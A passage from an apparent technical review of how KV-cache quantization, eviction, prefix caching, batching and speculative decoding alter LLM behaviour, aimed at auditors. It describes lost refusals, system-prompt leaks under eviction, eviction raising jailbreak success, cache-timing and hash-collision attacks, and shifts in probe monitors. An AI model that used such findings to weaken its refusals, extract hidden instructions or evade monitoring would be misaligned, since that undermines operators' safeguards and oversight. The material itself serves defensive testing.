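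Even that case looks less severe in a paired comparison. The percentages imply that Mistral refused 328 of the 520 requests with the 16-bit cache and 322 with the 4-bit one. With the 4-bit cache, it answered 50 requests that it had refused with the 16-bit one, and refused 44 that it had answered. The net change is not significant under McNemar's test (the statistic is about 0.4). An auditor could pass this build on its overall refusal rate, but would still need to read the 50 new answers.

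The 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B may be broken rather than specifically unsafe. The automated grader counted it as refusing 97% of harmless requests and only 10% of harmful ones. But two human readers, who were told to count nonsense as a refusal, found nearly the same rate of lost refusals.

#### The proposed mechanism and the repairs

The proposed explanation builds on earlier research that found refusal depends on a few directions in a model's activations. Perplexity depends on all the directions, so it can miss damage to those few. Finer quantization scales should help if the refusal signal is in channels with small values, which are rounded to zero when an outlier sets the scale. They can't help much if the signal is in the outlier channels themselves.

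To tell which case applies, Xu and colleagues first quantize one layer at a time and find the one that costs the most refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding the first layer's cache to 3 bits was enough to lose 69% of them. At that layer they compute

PCR = 1 − F(channel)/F(tensor),

where each F is the share of refusals lost, with per-channel scales or with one scale for the layer. If a single scale loses 40% of refusals and per-channel scales lose 10%, the PCR (per-channel reduction) is 75%. A high value suggests finer scales, and a low one suggests leaving the critical layers at 16 bits. The number of sensitive layers matters too.

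Some repairs work very well. Keeping the first two of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 4 cut lost refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%. Keeping the first four at 16 bits worked less well, so an operator can't assume that protecting more layers is better. The paper reports 7% extra memory, but that is the share of layers protected. Because those two layers take four times the space, the cache is about 21% larger than one stored entirely at 4 bits. For Gemma at 2 bits, giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut the loss from 91.8% to 2.7%. Mistral at 4 bits improved only from 15.2% to 7.3%.

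The diagnostic is less dependable than these results suggest. KIVI, which uses per-channel scales for keys and small groups for values, recovered 97% of the lost refusals at 2 bits in a model with a PCR of 75%, but only 22% in DeepSeek-7B, whose PCR was 87.5%. The diagnostic takes about 35 minutes of GPU time and is a sensible way to choose a repair, but the operator still has to measure refusals after applying it.

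#### Eight bits in production

Many servers use FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format with two versions, E4M3 and E5M2. E4M3 uses three bits for a number's digits and E5M2 uses two, and the remaining bits store its sign and magnitude. Xu and colleagues served Qwen2.5-7B through vLLM with each version. The model lost 7 of 99 refusals (7%) with E4M3 and 30 (30%) with E5M2, compared with 0.2% in their simulation of 8-bit integers. Because results differ this much between 8-bit formats, "8-bit cache" is too vague a description for a release record.

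The record should also include the scales. NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache* describes setting each layer's scale by running calibration text through the model and dividing the largest absolute value in that layer's cache by 448, the largest number E4M3 can hold. vLLM can instead leave every scale at 1.0 or estimate the scales from one batch of random tokens at start-up.

Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues found in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that larger models kept most of their ability with an FP8 cache. They used E4M3 with all scales set to 1.0 and also ran attention in FP8. Llama 3.3 70B kept 97–98% of its long-context score, and two Qwen models lost at most 2 points on reasoning tests. They didn't report refusals, so their results don't contradict the losses in Qwen2.5-7B.

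They did find one severe failure, in a task that hides a fact in 128,000 tokens of text, where accuracy fell from 91% to 13%. Nvidia's Hopper chips lose precision when they add up many FP8 products, and here the number of products equals the context length. Storing partial sums at full precision brought accuracy back to 89%. A short test would have missed the fault. Xu and colleagues had found no steady worsening with up to 8,192 tokens of filler, but they did the attention arithmetic at 16 bits, where this fault doesn't occur.

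### Eviction

Eviction removes tokens from the cache but not from the conversation the user sees. Policies use different criteria to predict which tokens the model won't need. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones and drops everything in between. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, and TOVA drops those with the lowest current attention. SnapKV keeps the earlier tokens that the last few tokens of the prompt attend to most. K-Norm uses only the length of each key vector and keeps the tokens with the shortest keys, since these tend to attract more attention.

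These eviction methods are all rules of thumb. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) proves that choosing the best tokens to drop is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. It also points out that eviction distorts the attention on the remaining tokens. If three tokens have weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, dropping the second raises the others to 71% and 29%, so the model gives them too much weight as well as losing the second token's content.

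#### Instructions that disappear

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested these five policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with 541 prompts from IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check. The models still followed some kinds of instruction under heavy eviction but quickly stopped following others as eviction increased, especially when a prompt contained several. A good average score can therefore hide an instruction that the model no longer follows at all.

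They then put the instructions in a system prompt, preceded by an order not to reveal them, and compressed only the system prompt. When a user asked for the instructions, the model revealed more of them as more tokens were evicted. It still followed the other instructions well, so an ordinary quality test would have missed the leak. At very high compression the model leaked less, because it had lost the instructions themselves.

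The eviction policies had dropped far more of the secrecy instruction than of the other instructions. When the researchers moved the secrecy instruction to the end, the policies kept more of it at the expense of the others. The effect was strongest with StreamingLLM and SnapKV. K-Norm dropped tokens almost evenly across the instructions but often dropped the wrong ones, so it led to leaks too.

Their remedy, fair eviction, gives each instruction a share of the cache in proportion to its length:

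b(X)/n(X) = b(Y)/n(Y),

where n is the number of tokens in an instruction and b the number kept. If a 1,000-token system prompt has 200 tokens of safety rules and 800 of other instructions, and the cache has room for 300, fair eviction keeps 60 and 240. The chosen policy then picks tokens within each part. A simpler alternative is a whitelist of tokens that the policy may never drop.

Chen and colleagues scored each remedy by averaging the gain in instruction-following accuracy and the drop in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1, at compression levels from 40% to 70%. Fair eviction improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 on Llama and 0.18 on Qwen, and SnapKV by about 0.05 on both. The gain for H2O on Llama was 0.006, less than its stated uncertainty of 0.013. Whitelisting helped more than fair eviction for every policy on Qwen except StreamingLLM.

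Equal treatment seems a poor goal for safety rules, since keeping 60 scattered tokens of a 200-token rule may not preserve its meaning. An operator could exempt the system prompt from eviction. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a 1,000-token prompt takes 0.33 gigabytes of cache, and users with the same prompt can share one copy. Evicting 70% of that copy would save only 0.23 gigabytes in total and a little attention computation.

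This study compressed a fixed prompt in advance. It didn't test policies that drop tokens during a conversation, when the user's next question is still unknown.

#### Eviction and jailbreaks

Eviction can also weaken refusals when the prompt contains no explicit safety rule. In *AnchorKV*, Ni and Lao (2026) used FastKV, which passes only some of the prompt's tokens to the later layers. Keeping a quarter of the tokens raised the success rate of jailbreaks against Llama 3.1 8B from 44.0% to 50.6% when the same model had written the attacks, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when another model had. Each rate is an average over ten runs.

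Ni and Lao suggest that the jailbreak's wrapping attracts most of the attention, so the policy drops the harmful words and leaves less in the later layers to trigger a refusal. This is plausible but unproven. An earlier method, RobustKV, drops low-attention tokens as a defence, on the theory that the model can't fulfil a request that is no longer in its cache. Ni and Lao also cite a finding that SnapKV at typical settings hardly changes how often jailbreaks succeed. The effect probably depends on which words are dropped, so results for one policy can't be assumed to hold for another.

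### Prefix reuse

Prefix caching reuses the entries for an opening that several prompts share, such as the earlier turns of a chat. A request is a hit if those entries are already stored and a miss if it has to compute them.

In exact arithmetic, reusing the cached entries for an identical opening passage doesn't change the model's output. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the entries for an opening passage don't depend on what follows. The entries are different if the same passage appears in the middle of another prompt, because different text comes before it.

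vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the engine finds a match. It divides the prompt into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and gives each full block a key, which is a hash of the previous block's key, the tokens in the block, and extras such as the identity of an image or a fine-tuned adapter. (These lookup keys are unrelated to the key vectors in attention.) If two prompts share their first 100 tokens, the second can reuse six blocks, or 96 tokens, and computes the rest. When memory fills up, the engine removes the least recently used blocks. vLLM calls this eviction too, but the next request that needs the text computes it again, so the model loses no information.

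#### Numerical differences

vLLM's page promises that prefix caching "won't change model outputs". In practice it can, because an engine that computes 20 new tokens may add numbers in a different order from one that computes 2,000.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how often prefix reuse changes an agent's run, in which one changed token can alter a tool call and then everything after it. The tests used 80 multi-turn tasks that required tools, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. Without prefix reuse, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability in all ten configurations. With reuse, Qwen2.5-7B's run differed from the recomputed one in 37.4% of tasks at 16 bits and 82.5% with 4-bit weights, averaged over ten server histories in llama.cpp.

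When the researchers ran the same rounded 4-bit weights through 16-bit kernels, the rate was no longer detectably different from the original model's, so the rounding was not the main cause. Reuse seems to cause larger numerical shifts in the kernels that llama.cpp uses for quantized weights.

On school mathematics, some wrong answers became right and some right answers became wrong, with no detectable net change in accuracy. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* treats the numerical difference as negligible, which is reasonable for average quality but not for reproducing an agent's actions. An exact replay also needs the state of the cache, which the request doesn't include.

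#### Bugs

Rounding differences start small and push results in both directions. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a vLLM bug report in which accuracy fell from about 78% to 60% when prefix caching interacted with recomputation. Such a large, one-sided loss is hard to explain by rounding differences from the order of addition. An auditor who sees something similar should look for a software fault before debating what margin of loss is acceptable.

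A wrong cache key is worse, because the model then continues from someone else's text or image. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that several engines made keys with weak hash functions, so an attacker could construct a different text with the same key. vLLM also identified images by raw pixels, ignoring dimensions and colour palette, so two different images could share an entry. Wu and colleagues recommend that keys cover everything that affects the stored result, keep users' domains separate and use a cryptographic hash.

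vLLM has since adopted fixes, and SHA-256 has been its default since version 0.11. It still offers a faster, weaker hash, so the auditor should check the setting. If cached entries can outlive a server restart, their keys also have to identify the model version and the cache's precision. Otherwise a new release could read entries that the old one wrote.

Some services also use a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. The approved model doesn't run for these requests, so the release record should list the cache as a separate way of answering them.

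#### Isolation between customers

A cache shared between customers can leak information even when every output is correct. Hits are faster than misses, so one customer can learn from response times whether another recently sent a particular text. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the strength of this timing signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware.

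Cache hits can still be detected when they are delayed until they look like misses. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, show that the time a hit saves also benefits the requests waiting behind it, so the saving remains visible there. On one vLLM server at up to half its capacity, a single probe was at least 98 percentage points more likely to give the answer "cached" when a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache than when it wasn't. They also prove that any speed-up customers can notice from one another's text reveals some information about that text.

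Commercial providers usually restrict sharing to one organization, workspace or account, and keep entries for five minutes to 24 hours. Restricting sharing protects one account from another, but it doesn't protect users of the same account from each other, and a reseller or an app may serve thousands of people through a single account. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group that trusts its members. A salt is an extra value in the first block's key. Every later key depends on the first, so requests with different salts never share entries.

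vLLM's documentation describes this protection as free of performance costs. It isn't free if many customers use the same system prompt. In the running example, a 1,000-token prompt takes 0.33 gigabytes when everyone shares it, and 328 gigabytes if 1,000 customers each have their own copy in memory at once.

### Testing the cache

For these tests, the reference deployment should use a 16-bit cache with no eviction and no prefix reuse.

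An audit should test long inputs first, because the worst FP8 fault appeared only there. The tests should reach the longest context the service accepts and place the needed facts at the beginning, in the middle and near the end. The middle is especially important when testing eviction, since StreamingLLM drops it by design. Some tasks should require the model to combine details from several places, because finding one hidden sentence isn't a sufficient test.

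When a prompt contains several instructions, the auditor should score each one separately. One instruction should be a safety or confidentiality rule near the start of the prompt, followed by enough text to trigger eviction. The auditor can then reorder the instructions and see whether a different one fails. If the engine can list the tokens that remain in the cache, the list shows whether the eviction policy removed the rule or the model failed to follow it.

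The auditor should also test the same rule in a long chat. They can check it in the first turn, ask ordinary questions until the cache reaches its limit, and then check it again. Multi-turn pressure can reveal problems with a cache format even without eviction. In Xu and colleagues' tests with adversarial conversations, Qwen2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals when using a 4-bit cache, while Mistral-7B lost none.

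The cache needs a separate test under memory pressure, because a server with plenty of free memory may never drop or rebuild an entry. Tests on a lightly loaded server can therefore miss faults that occur at busy times. The auditor can reduce the memory available to the cache, send many long requests and compare the results with those from a server with ample memory.

To compare hits with misses, the auditor sends each prompt four times, twice with reuse off and twice with stored entries. The auditor attributes a difference to the cache only if the two runs in each condition match. The auditor should also use the server's count of reused tokens to confirm which requests were hits. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache returned success but left the entries in place.

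Testing cache isolation requires two accounts, or two end users of the same app. One sends a long, invented text, and then the other sends the same text. The server should log no reused tokens for the second request. If it logs any, the two share a cache, even if every answer was correct.

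## Batching: how other users' requests can change an output

Even at temperature 0 and with the same cache settings, a server can answer the same prompt differently at quiet and busy times. It processes each request in a batch with other users' requests, and the batch size affects how the chip rounds its results.

### How a batch forms

A 500-token answer takes about 500 passes through the model, and with continuous batching, the other requests in the batch can change on any pass.

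Chunked prefill adds pieces of long prompts to the same passes. vLLM turns it on by default when possible. Each pass has a token budget, and requests that are already decoding get one token each before any prompt is processed. Waiting prompts share the rest, and the scheduler splits any prompt that doesn't fit. Suppose the budget is 2,048 tokens and a user sends a 3,000-token prompt. The first chunk has 2,000 tokens if 48 other requests are decoding, and 2,040 if only 8 are.

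In exact arithmetic neither the neighbours nor the cuts would matter, because the model's formulas treat each request separately.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers do this arithmetic in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. When a large and a small number are added, the last digits of the small one can be lost, so the order of the additions affects the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis that the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

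(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros. The format keeps about 16 digits, so in the first line 0.1 is lost when it is added to the large number. In the second line the large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

Language models usually run in much coarser formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, and the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding each of them to 1 in turn leaves exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same answer.

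### Why the batch changes the order

Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a sum of thousands of products. A large batch gives every GPU core whole sums to calculate, but a small batch would leave many cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts afterwards. For example, one core might add all 4,096 products of a sum when the batch is large, while four cores might add 1,024 each when it is small. The software can also use a different chip instruction for small batches, with its own order of addition.

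Attention has the same problem, because it adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows code in which the batch size determines how many parts the attention sum is split into. Chunked prefill can also change how the sum is grouped, because some kernels process cached and new tokens separately, in blocks of, say, 32. A 128-token prompt fills four blocks if the engine processes it all at once. If 80 tokens are already in the cache and 48 are new, the cached tokens take three blocks and the new ones take two, so the additions are grouped differently.

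Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. But when the company multiplied a single row by a matrix, and then did the same with that row in a 2,048-row batch, the row's result changed. Many engineers, as well as Yuan and colleagues, attribute the variation to random timing, because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their partial results as they arrive. Thinking Machines agrees that such operations, called atomic adds, give unpredictable results, but points out that a language model's forward pass normally contains none. Software libraries can combine partial sums in a fixed order with almost no loss of performance.

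The server is therefore deterministic only in the sense that the same requests in the same batches would produce the same answers. An individual user still sees variation, because nobody can choose which other requests arrive. This variation can also occur on CPUs.

### From a rounding difference to a different text

Most rounding differences have no visible effect. They matter when two tokens are almost tied, as in this invented example.

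| First token of the answer | Logit when the request runs alone | Logit in a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| "I", as in "I can't help with that" | 18.40 | 18.38 |
| "Here", as in "Here are the steps" | 18.37 | 18.39 |

Greedy decoding starts a refusal in one case and an answer in the other, and the rest of each response follows from that first token. If the first token's logit had been 20.40 when the request ran alone, a shift of 0.02 would not have changed which token was selected.

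Yuan and colleagues recorded the probabilities at the point where two runs of a model diverged. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, while in the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are correct, and most of the variation arose later in the answers. With batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of addition fixed but run more slowly, all 1,000 answers were the same. This is strong evidence for the company's diagnosis, since random timing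 would still have produced differences.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions in three models. The median gap ranged from 4 to 19 across the models, but about 1% of gaps were below 0.1. A long answer therefore has many positions where a small shift in the logits could change the chosen token and the text after it. They also repeated greedy runs on the same GPU with the requests batched differently. Between 6 and 25% of the answers changed in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and none changed in the other two, which both used a set of 30 mathematics problems.

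### More chips and different hardware

Tensor parallelism also changes the order of addition. In some layers, each chip computes complete entries of the result, so the number of chips doesn't affect the order. In others, each chip computes only part of every sum, and the chips then add their parts together. For example, eight numbers would be split into two sums of four on two chips, but into four sums of two on four chips.

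In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 1, 2, 4 or 8 chips at three batch sizes, with a fixed random seed. For every problem in a set of competition problems, the 12 configurations produced 12 different texts. With batch-invariant kernels alone, they still produced about 8 different texts per problem on average, because these kernels don't hold the order of addition between chips constant.

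Outputs can also vary between GPU models. Software libraries use different kernels for each model, and the circuits that multiply matrices round differently from one chip generation to the next, in ways Nvidia hasn't documented. When Cooper and colleagues compared greedily decoded answers on three types of Nvidia GPU, the text differed on at least one type for between 31% and 100% of the problems.

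A simple calculation shows why the figures are so high. Moving to another GPU typically changed the gap between the top two logits by 0.06. If about 0.6% of gaps are smaller than that, and half the shifts go in the direction that reverses the order, each token has a 0.3% chance of changing. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one change is

1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%.

Higher precision makes the shifts smaller, but even a small shift can change the output when the top candidate tokens are nearly tied. In these tests, running the calculations in 32 bits cut the differences between GPUs to at most about 0.5% of problems.

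These differences can look large in scores on a small benchmark. Yuan and colleagues tested a reasoning model with BF16 and greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a benchmark of 30 problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, it was 1 percentage point.

Auditors also need to rule out differences in the prompt before blaming the hardware. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date, so the prompt changes at midnight. Cooper and colleagues found that when a set of runs continued past midnight, the new date alone could make as many as 37.6% of prompts appear to give different answers on different GPUs.

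### Mixture-of-experts models

Some models depend more directly on the batch. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a large part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) explains that in the standard design, the router chooses experts separately for each token. Other requests can then affect a token's output only through rounding, although a small shift in the router's scores can send the token to different experts.

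That changes if the operator limits how many tokens an expert may take. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) gives the usual limit as

capacity = k × C × tokens in the batch / number of experts,

where k is the number of experts per token and C sets the amount of slack. With 64 tokens, 8 experts, two experts per token and C = 1, each expert can take 16 tokens. If 20 tokens need the same expert, four of them lose its contribution. In the simple version the software assigns tokens in order, so a request can lose out because of its position in the batch.

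Capacity limits were first used in training. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) applies them to serving, where one overloaded expert can delay all the others. Newer methods let the whole batch influence the choice of experts to read fewer weights from memory. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) tries to minimize the number of different experts a batch uses, and *BASE* (2026) picks one limited set of experts for all requests in the batch.

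With any of these methods, another request in the batch can change the calculation itself, even in exact arithmetic, and batch-invariant kernels can't prevent that. The Qwen model in the Feynman experiment is a mixture of experts, but capacity limits probably didn't affect its answers, since batch-invariant kernels made them all identical. Auditors should treat capacity limits and batch-wide expert selection as approximations, like cache eviction, and check that the release record lists them.

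### Does batching change refusals?

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, combining four studies. The first tested three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32, with greedy decoding. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for bias. Questions about general knowledge, reasoning and common misconceptions served as capability controls.

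Across 31,410 scored answers, the automated label changed for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the controls. In a smaller repeat on prompts chosen because they seemed sensitive, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%. Most of these runs sent requests to the server at the same moment, which doesn't guarantee that it processes them together. Kadadekar therefore also submitted prompts as explicit batches, which changed 0.80% of the safety labels. The two methods agreed 99.4% of the time.

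A single reviewer read 63 candidate flips and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. The rest were grading errors, such as a reworded refusal that the software had counted as an answer. This lowered the estimated rate from 0.51% to about 0.16%, almost the same as the rate for the controls, so the extra flips on safety prompts may have come mostly from the grader.

#### The larger studies

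The second study covered 15 models and 127,224 records, and safety labels changed slightly less often than capability labels (0.94 times the rate), so Kadadekar withdrew the suggestion that batching affects safety more than other behaviour. Safety flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, but the type of safety training didn't explain the differences. The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often its text changed at all under batching (a correlation of 0.91). Some correlation is inevitable, because a label can't change unless the text does, but counting changed texts is still an easy way to find models that need closer testing.

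In the third study, Kadadekar varied which other requests shared a continuous batch. The study found no overall effect, but it could easily have missed a small one. It could detect only differences of at least 4.7 points, about 30 times the corrected rate from the first study, and server records confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

The studies disagree about whether the flips make models less safe.

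| Study | Flips towards unsafe behaviour | Flips towards safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Three small models | 26 | 18 |
| 15 models | 81 | 159 |
| Different neighbours in a continuous batch | 28 | 3 |

The last row pools three test conditions, so its 31 flips may be less worrying than they look. If the same few prompts flipped in more than one condition, the total is weaker evidence than flips in 31 different prompts would be.

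In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning, on one type of GPU, 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first study. Standard vLLM changed 22 of the labels, all on safety prompts, and batch-invariant kernels changed none. This is good evidence that rounding caused those changes, at least in three small models on one version of vLLM. Nobody has shown the same for very large models or for servers that use tensor parallelism.

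#### Monitors

Some operators also monitor a model with probes, small classifiers that check its internal activations for signs of misuse. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether changing the batch size or number format alters their classifications. When the probe was applied to the prompt, only 0.076% of classifications changed. When it was applied to generated text, 12.9% changed if the two runs had produced different tokens, compared with 0.12–0.15% if the tokens were the same. The changes therefore came mostly from differences in the generated text, which were common. In BF16, 25% of the texts had diverged by the 20th token after a change of batch size. Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, so the figures for misuse may differ.

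### A low rate in a busy service

If a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a day, a flip rate of 0.16% means about 160 changed decisions. The effect on safety depends on how many of those changes are from refusing to answering and how many are the reverse. The service would give about 50 fewer harmful answers a day with the balance found in the 15-model study, or about 130 more with the balance found in the study of different neighbours. The flip rate is too uncertain to use either number as a forecast.

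For most services, ordinary sampling causes far more variation. In the invented example above, suppose the two tokens are the only candidates and the temperature is 1. The chance of starting with "Here" is 49.3% when the request runs alone and 50.2% in the batch. Batching adds one percentage point to a risk that was already close to a coin toss. More generally, if the gap between two candidates' logits changes by a small amount d, the probability p of either one changes by about

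p × (1 − p) × d.

The change is greatest at 50% and almost disappears near 0 or 100%. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in four models on four types of chip and concluded that the noise can substantially affect text at temperatures above zero. That is true of any single answer, but the effect on average behaviour seems small. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems, BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.7 points across configurations. Changing the random seed alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points, so the rounding differences had no more effect than a new seed could.

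Batching matters more when the operator has removed the other sources of randomness. At temperature 0, resending a refused request should produce the same refusal, but if the decision was nearly tied, a different batch can change the result. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes generating the first few tokens greedily to see whether the model refuses, and sampling at a high temperature only if it doesn't. There, a rounding difference from batching in those first tokens could decide whether the user gets a refusal.

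Kadadekar recommends checking quantization first, because its effects were much larger in related tests, and then testing refusals and capability controls at the batch settings the service uses. Tests under load can also reveal software faults that appear only at certain batch sizes. These tests need many prompts. At a flip rate of 0.16%, the rule of three gives about 1,900 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip.

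## Speculative decoding, sampling code and routing

Some of the best-documented faults in live AI services came from the code around the model, which picks a server, builds the prompt and turns logits into text. The weights and their precision were unchanged. Speculative decoding is part of this code, and it is unusual because there is a mathematical proof that it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

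### Why speculative decoding is exact

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, gave the standard rule for deciding which of a cheap draft model's guesses to keep. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's, both after temperature and top-p. The server accepts the draft token with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

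At the first rejection, speculative decoding discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled to sum to 1. If it accepts every guess, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities.

Suppose an answer can start only with "Here", which leads to compliance, or "I", which leads to a refusal. The large model gives them p = (0.6, 0.4) and the draft model q = (0.8, 0.2). The draft model proposes "Here" too often, so the server accepts it only 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the time. It always accepts "I". Rejections happen 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of the time, and since p − q is positive only for "I", the replacement is always "I". The totals are

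"Here": 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6

"I": 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4,

exactly the large model's probabilities.

The same argument works for any vocabulary. A token appears as an accepted guess with probability min(p, q). The total chance of a rejection equals the sum of the positive parts of p − q, so the rescaling cancels and the token appears as a replacement with probability p − min(p, q), which brings its total probability to p.

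A bad draft model therefore slows the service without making its answers worse. In the example, the server accepts 80% of guesses. If that rate held throughout, four guesses per pass would yield an average of (1 − 0.8⁵)/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model. The proof also means that an auditor doesn't need to evaluate the draft model's safety separately, as long as the server follows the rule.

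### Relaxed acceptance rules

Some servers don't follow this procedure and, for example, draw the replacement from p instead of from p − q. In the example, "Here" then appears 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 72% of the time, and refusals fall from 40% to 28%. The text still reads well, so nobody would notice the change from a few samples. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this shortcut as widely used in practice.

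Other rules are designed to accept more guesses. Leviathan and colleagues proposed "lenience", which multiplies q by a factor below 1 before the comparison. With a factor of 0.5, the server in the example accepts every guess, so users get the draft model's 80% and 20%. At that factor, no token can become more than twice as likely as it should be, but there is no limit on how much less likely it can become, so lenience could make the opening of a refusal much rarer.

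*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) compared several relaxed rules. Lenience kept task scores close to those of the exact rule. Rules that accept any guess that is plausible enough under the large model did worse, because the choice among plausible tokens then follows the draft model's probabilities. One such rule lowered accuracy by 0.38 points on school mathematics and 6.67 points on competition problems. Under EAGLE-3, a popular drafting system, another rule produced text about 23% faster but scored 27.9% on a multilingual test, against 36.7% for the fair baseline.

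Ignoring implausible tokens can by itself improve a model's scores, but earlier papers had compared their relaxed acceptance rules with a large model that didn't ignore them. The fair comparison applies the same filter to the large model and then uses exact acceptance.

The benchmarks covered mathematics, code, multilingual knowledge and tool use, but not refusals. Some tests paired a 72-billion-parameter model with a half-billion-parameter draft model. If the draft model refuses less reliably, a relaxed acceptance rule could make the deployed system somewhat less reliable at refusing too. The release record should therefore give the acceptance rule and its thresholds, and the auditor should treat a relaxed rule as an approximation that needs the full set of behaviour tests.

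### Rounding differences and bugs

Even with the exact rule, speculative decoding is subject to rounding error. vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* describes the method as lossless only up to the precision of the hardware. Checking five tokens in one pass can round differently from computing them one at a time, for the same reason that batch size can affect results.

Speculative decoding can change a model's answers even at temperature 0. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) ran a small Qwen model with up to four guessed tokens per pass, and 90 of 150 answers differed from ordinary decoding within 128 tokens. Repeating ordinary decoding changed none of 60 answers. Every first difference occurred where the top two tokens were nearly tied. When they padded every pass to the same width with dummy tokens, answers with and without guesses matched on all 100 prompts tested.

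Auditors can also tell rounding from a logic error by comparing outputs at higher precision, which removes differences caused by rounding. If the outputs still differ in 32 bits, the auditor should suspect a bug. Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026), in *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, tested a method that its developers call strictly lossless. On 1,190 prompts, it reproduced the original model's text 45% of the time in BF16, 87% in FP16 (a 16-bit format that keeps more digits) and 100% in 32 bits. Task scores showed no systematic loss.

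Bugs can be much more destructive. *Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right* (Zhang, Dey and colleagues, 2025) tested two public research implementations that combine speculative decoding with batching. Their output matched that of ordinary decoding on fewer than 4% of prompts, and some answers were just "not not not". One implementation drew the extra token from the draft model instead of the large one. Both also mishandled the cache when requests in the same batch had different numbers of guesses accepted, a fault that can't occur with one request at a time. A corrected version matched ordinary decoding about 95% of the time.

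The match rate needs a control, though, because batching alone can change a model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues batched four requests without any speculation, one model gave the same answer as it did when run one request at a time on only 54% of prompts.

#### Rules that speculation switches off

Operators often adjust the logits before sampling, for example to ban words, penalize repetition or force a minimum length. The proof assumes that p includes these adjustments and that the code making them receives the correct earlier tokens. *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where this fails.

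In llama-cpp-python, the minimum-length rule counted guessed tokens that the model hadn't yet checked, so the model could stop too early. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the guidance setting, which strengthens the prompt's influence, kept information from guesses that the model hadn't accepted. On one prompt, selected in a pilot run, the share of answers starting with a token from a preset group fell from 80% to 14% when speculative decoding was turned on.

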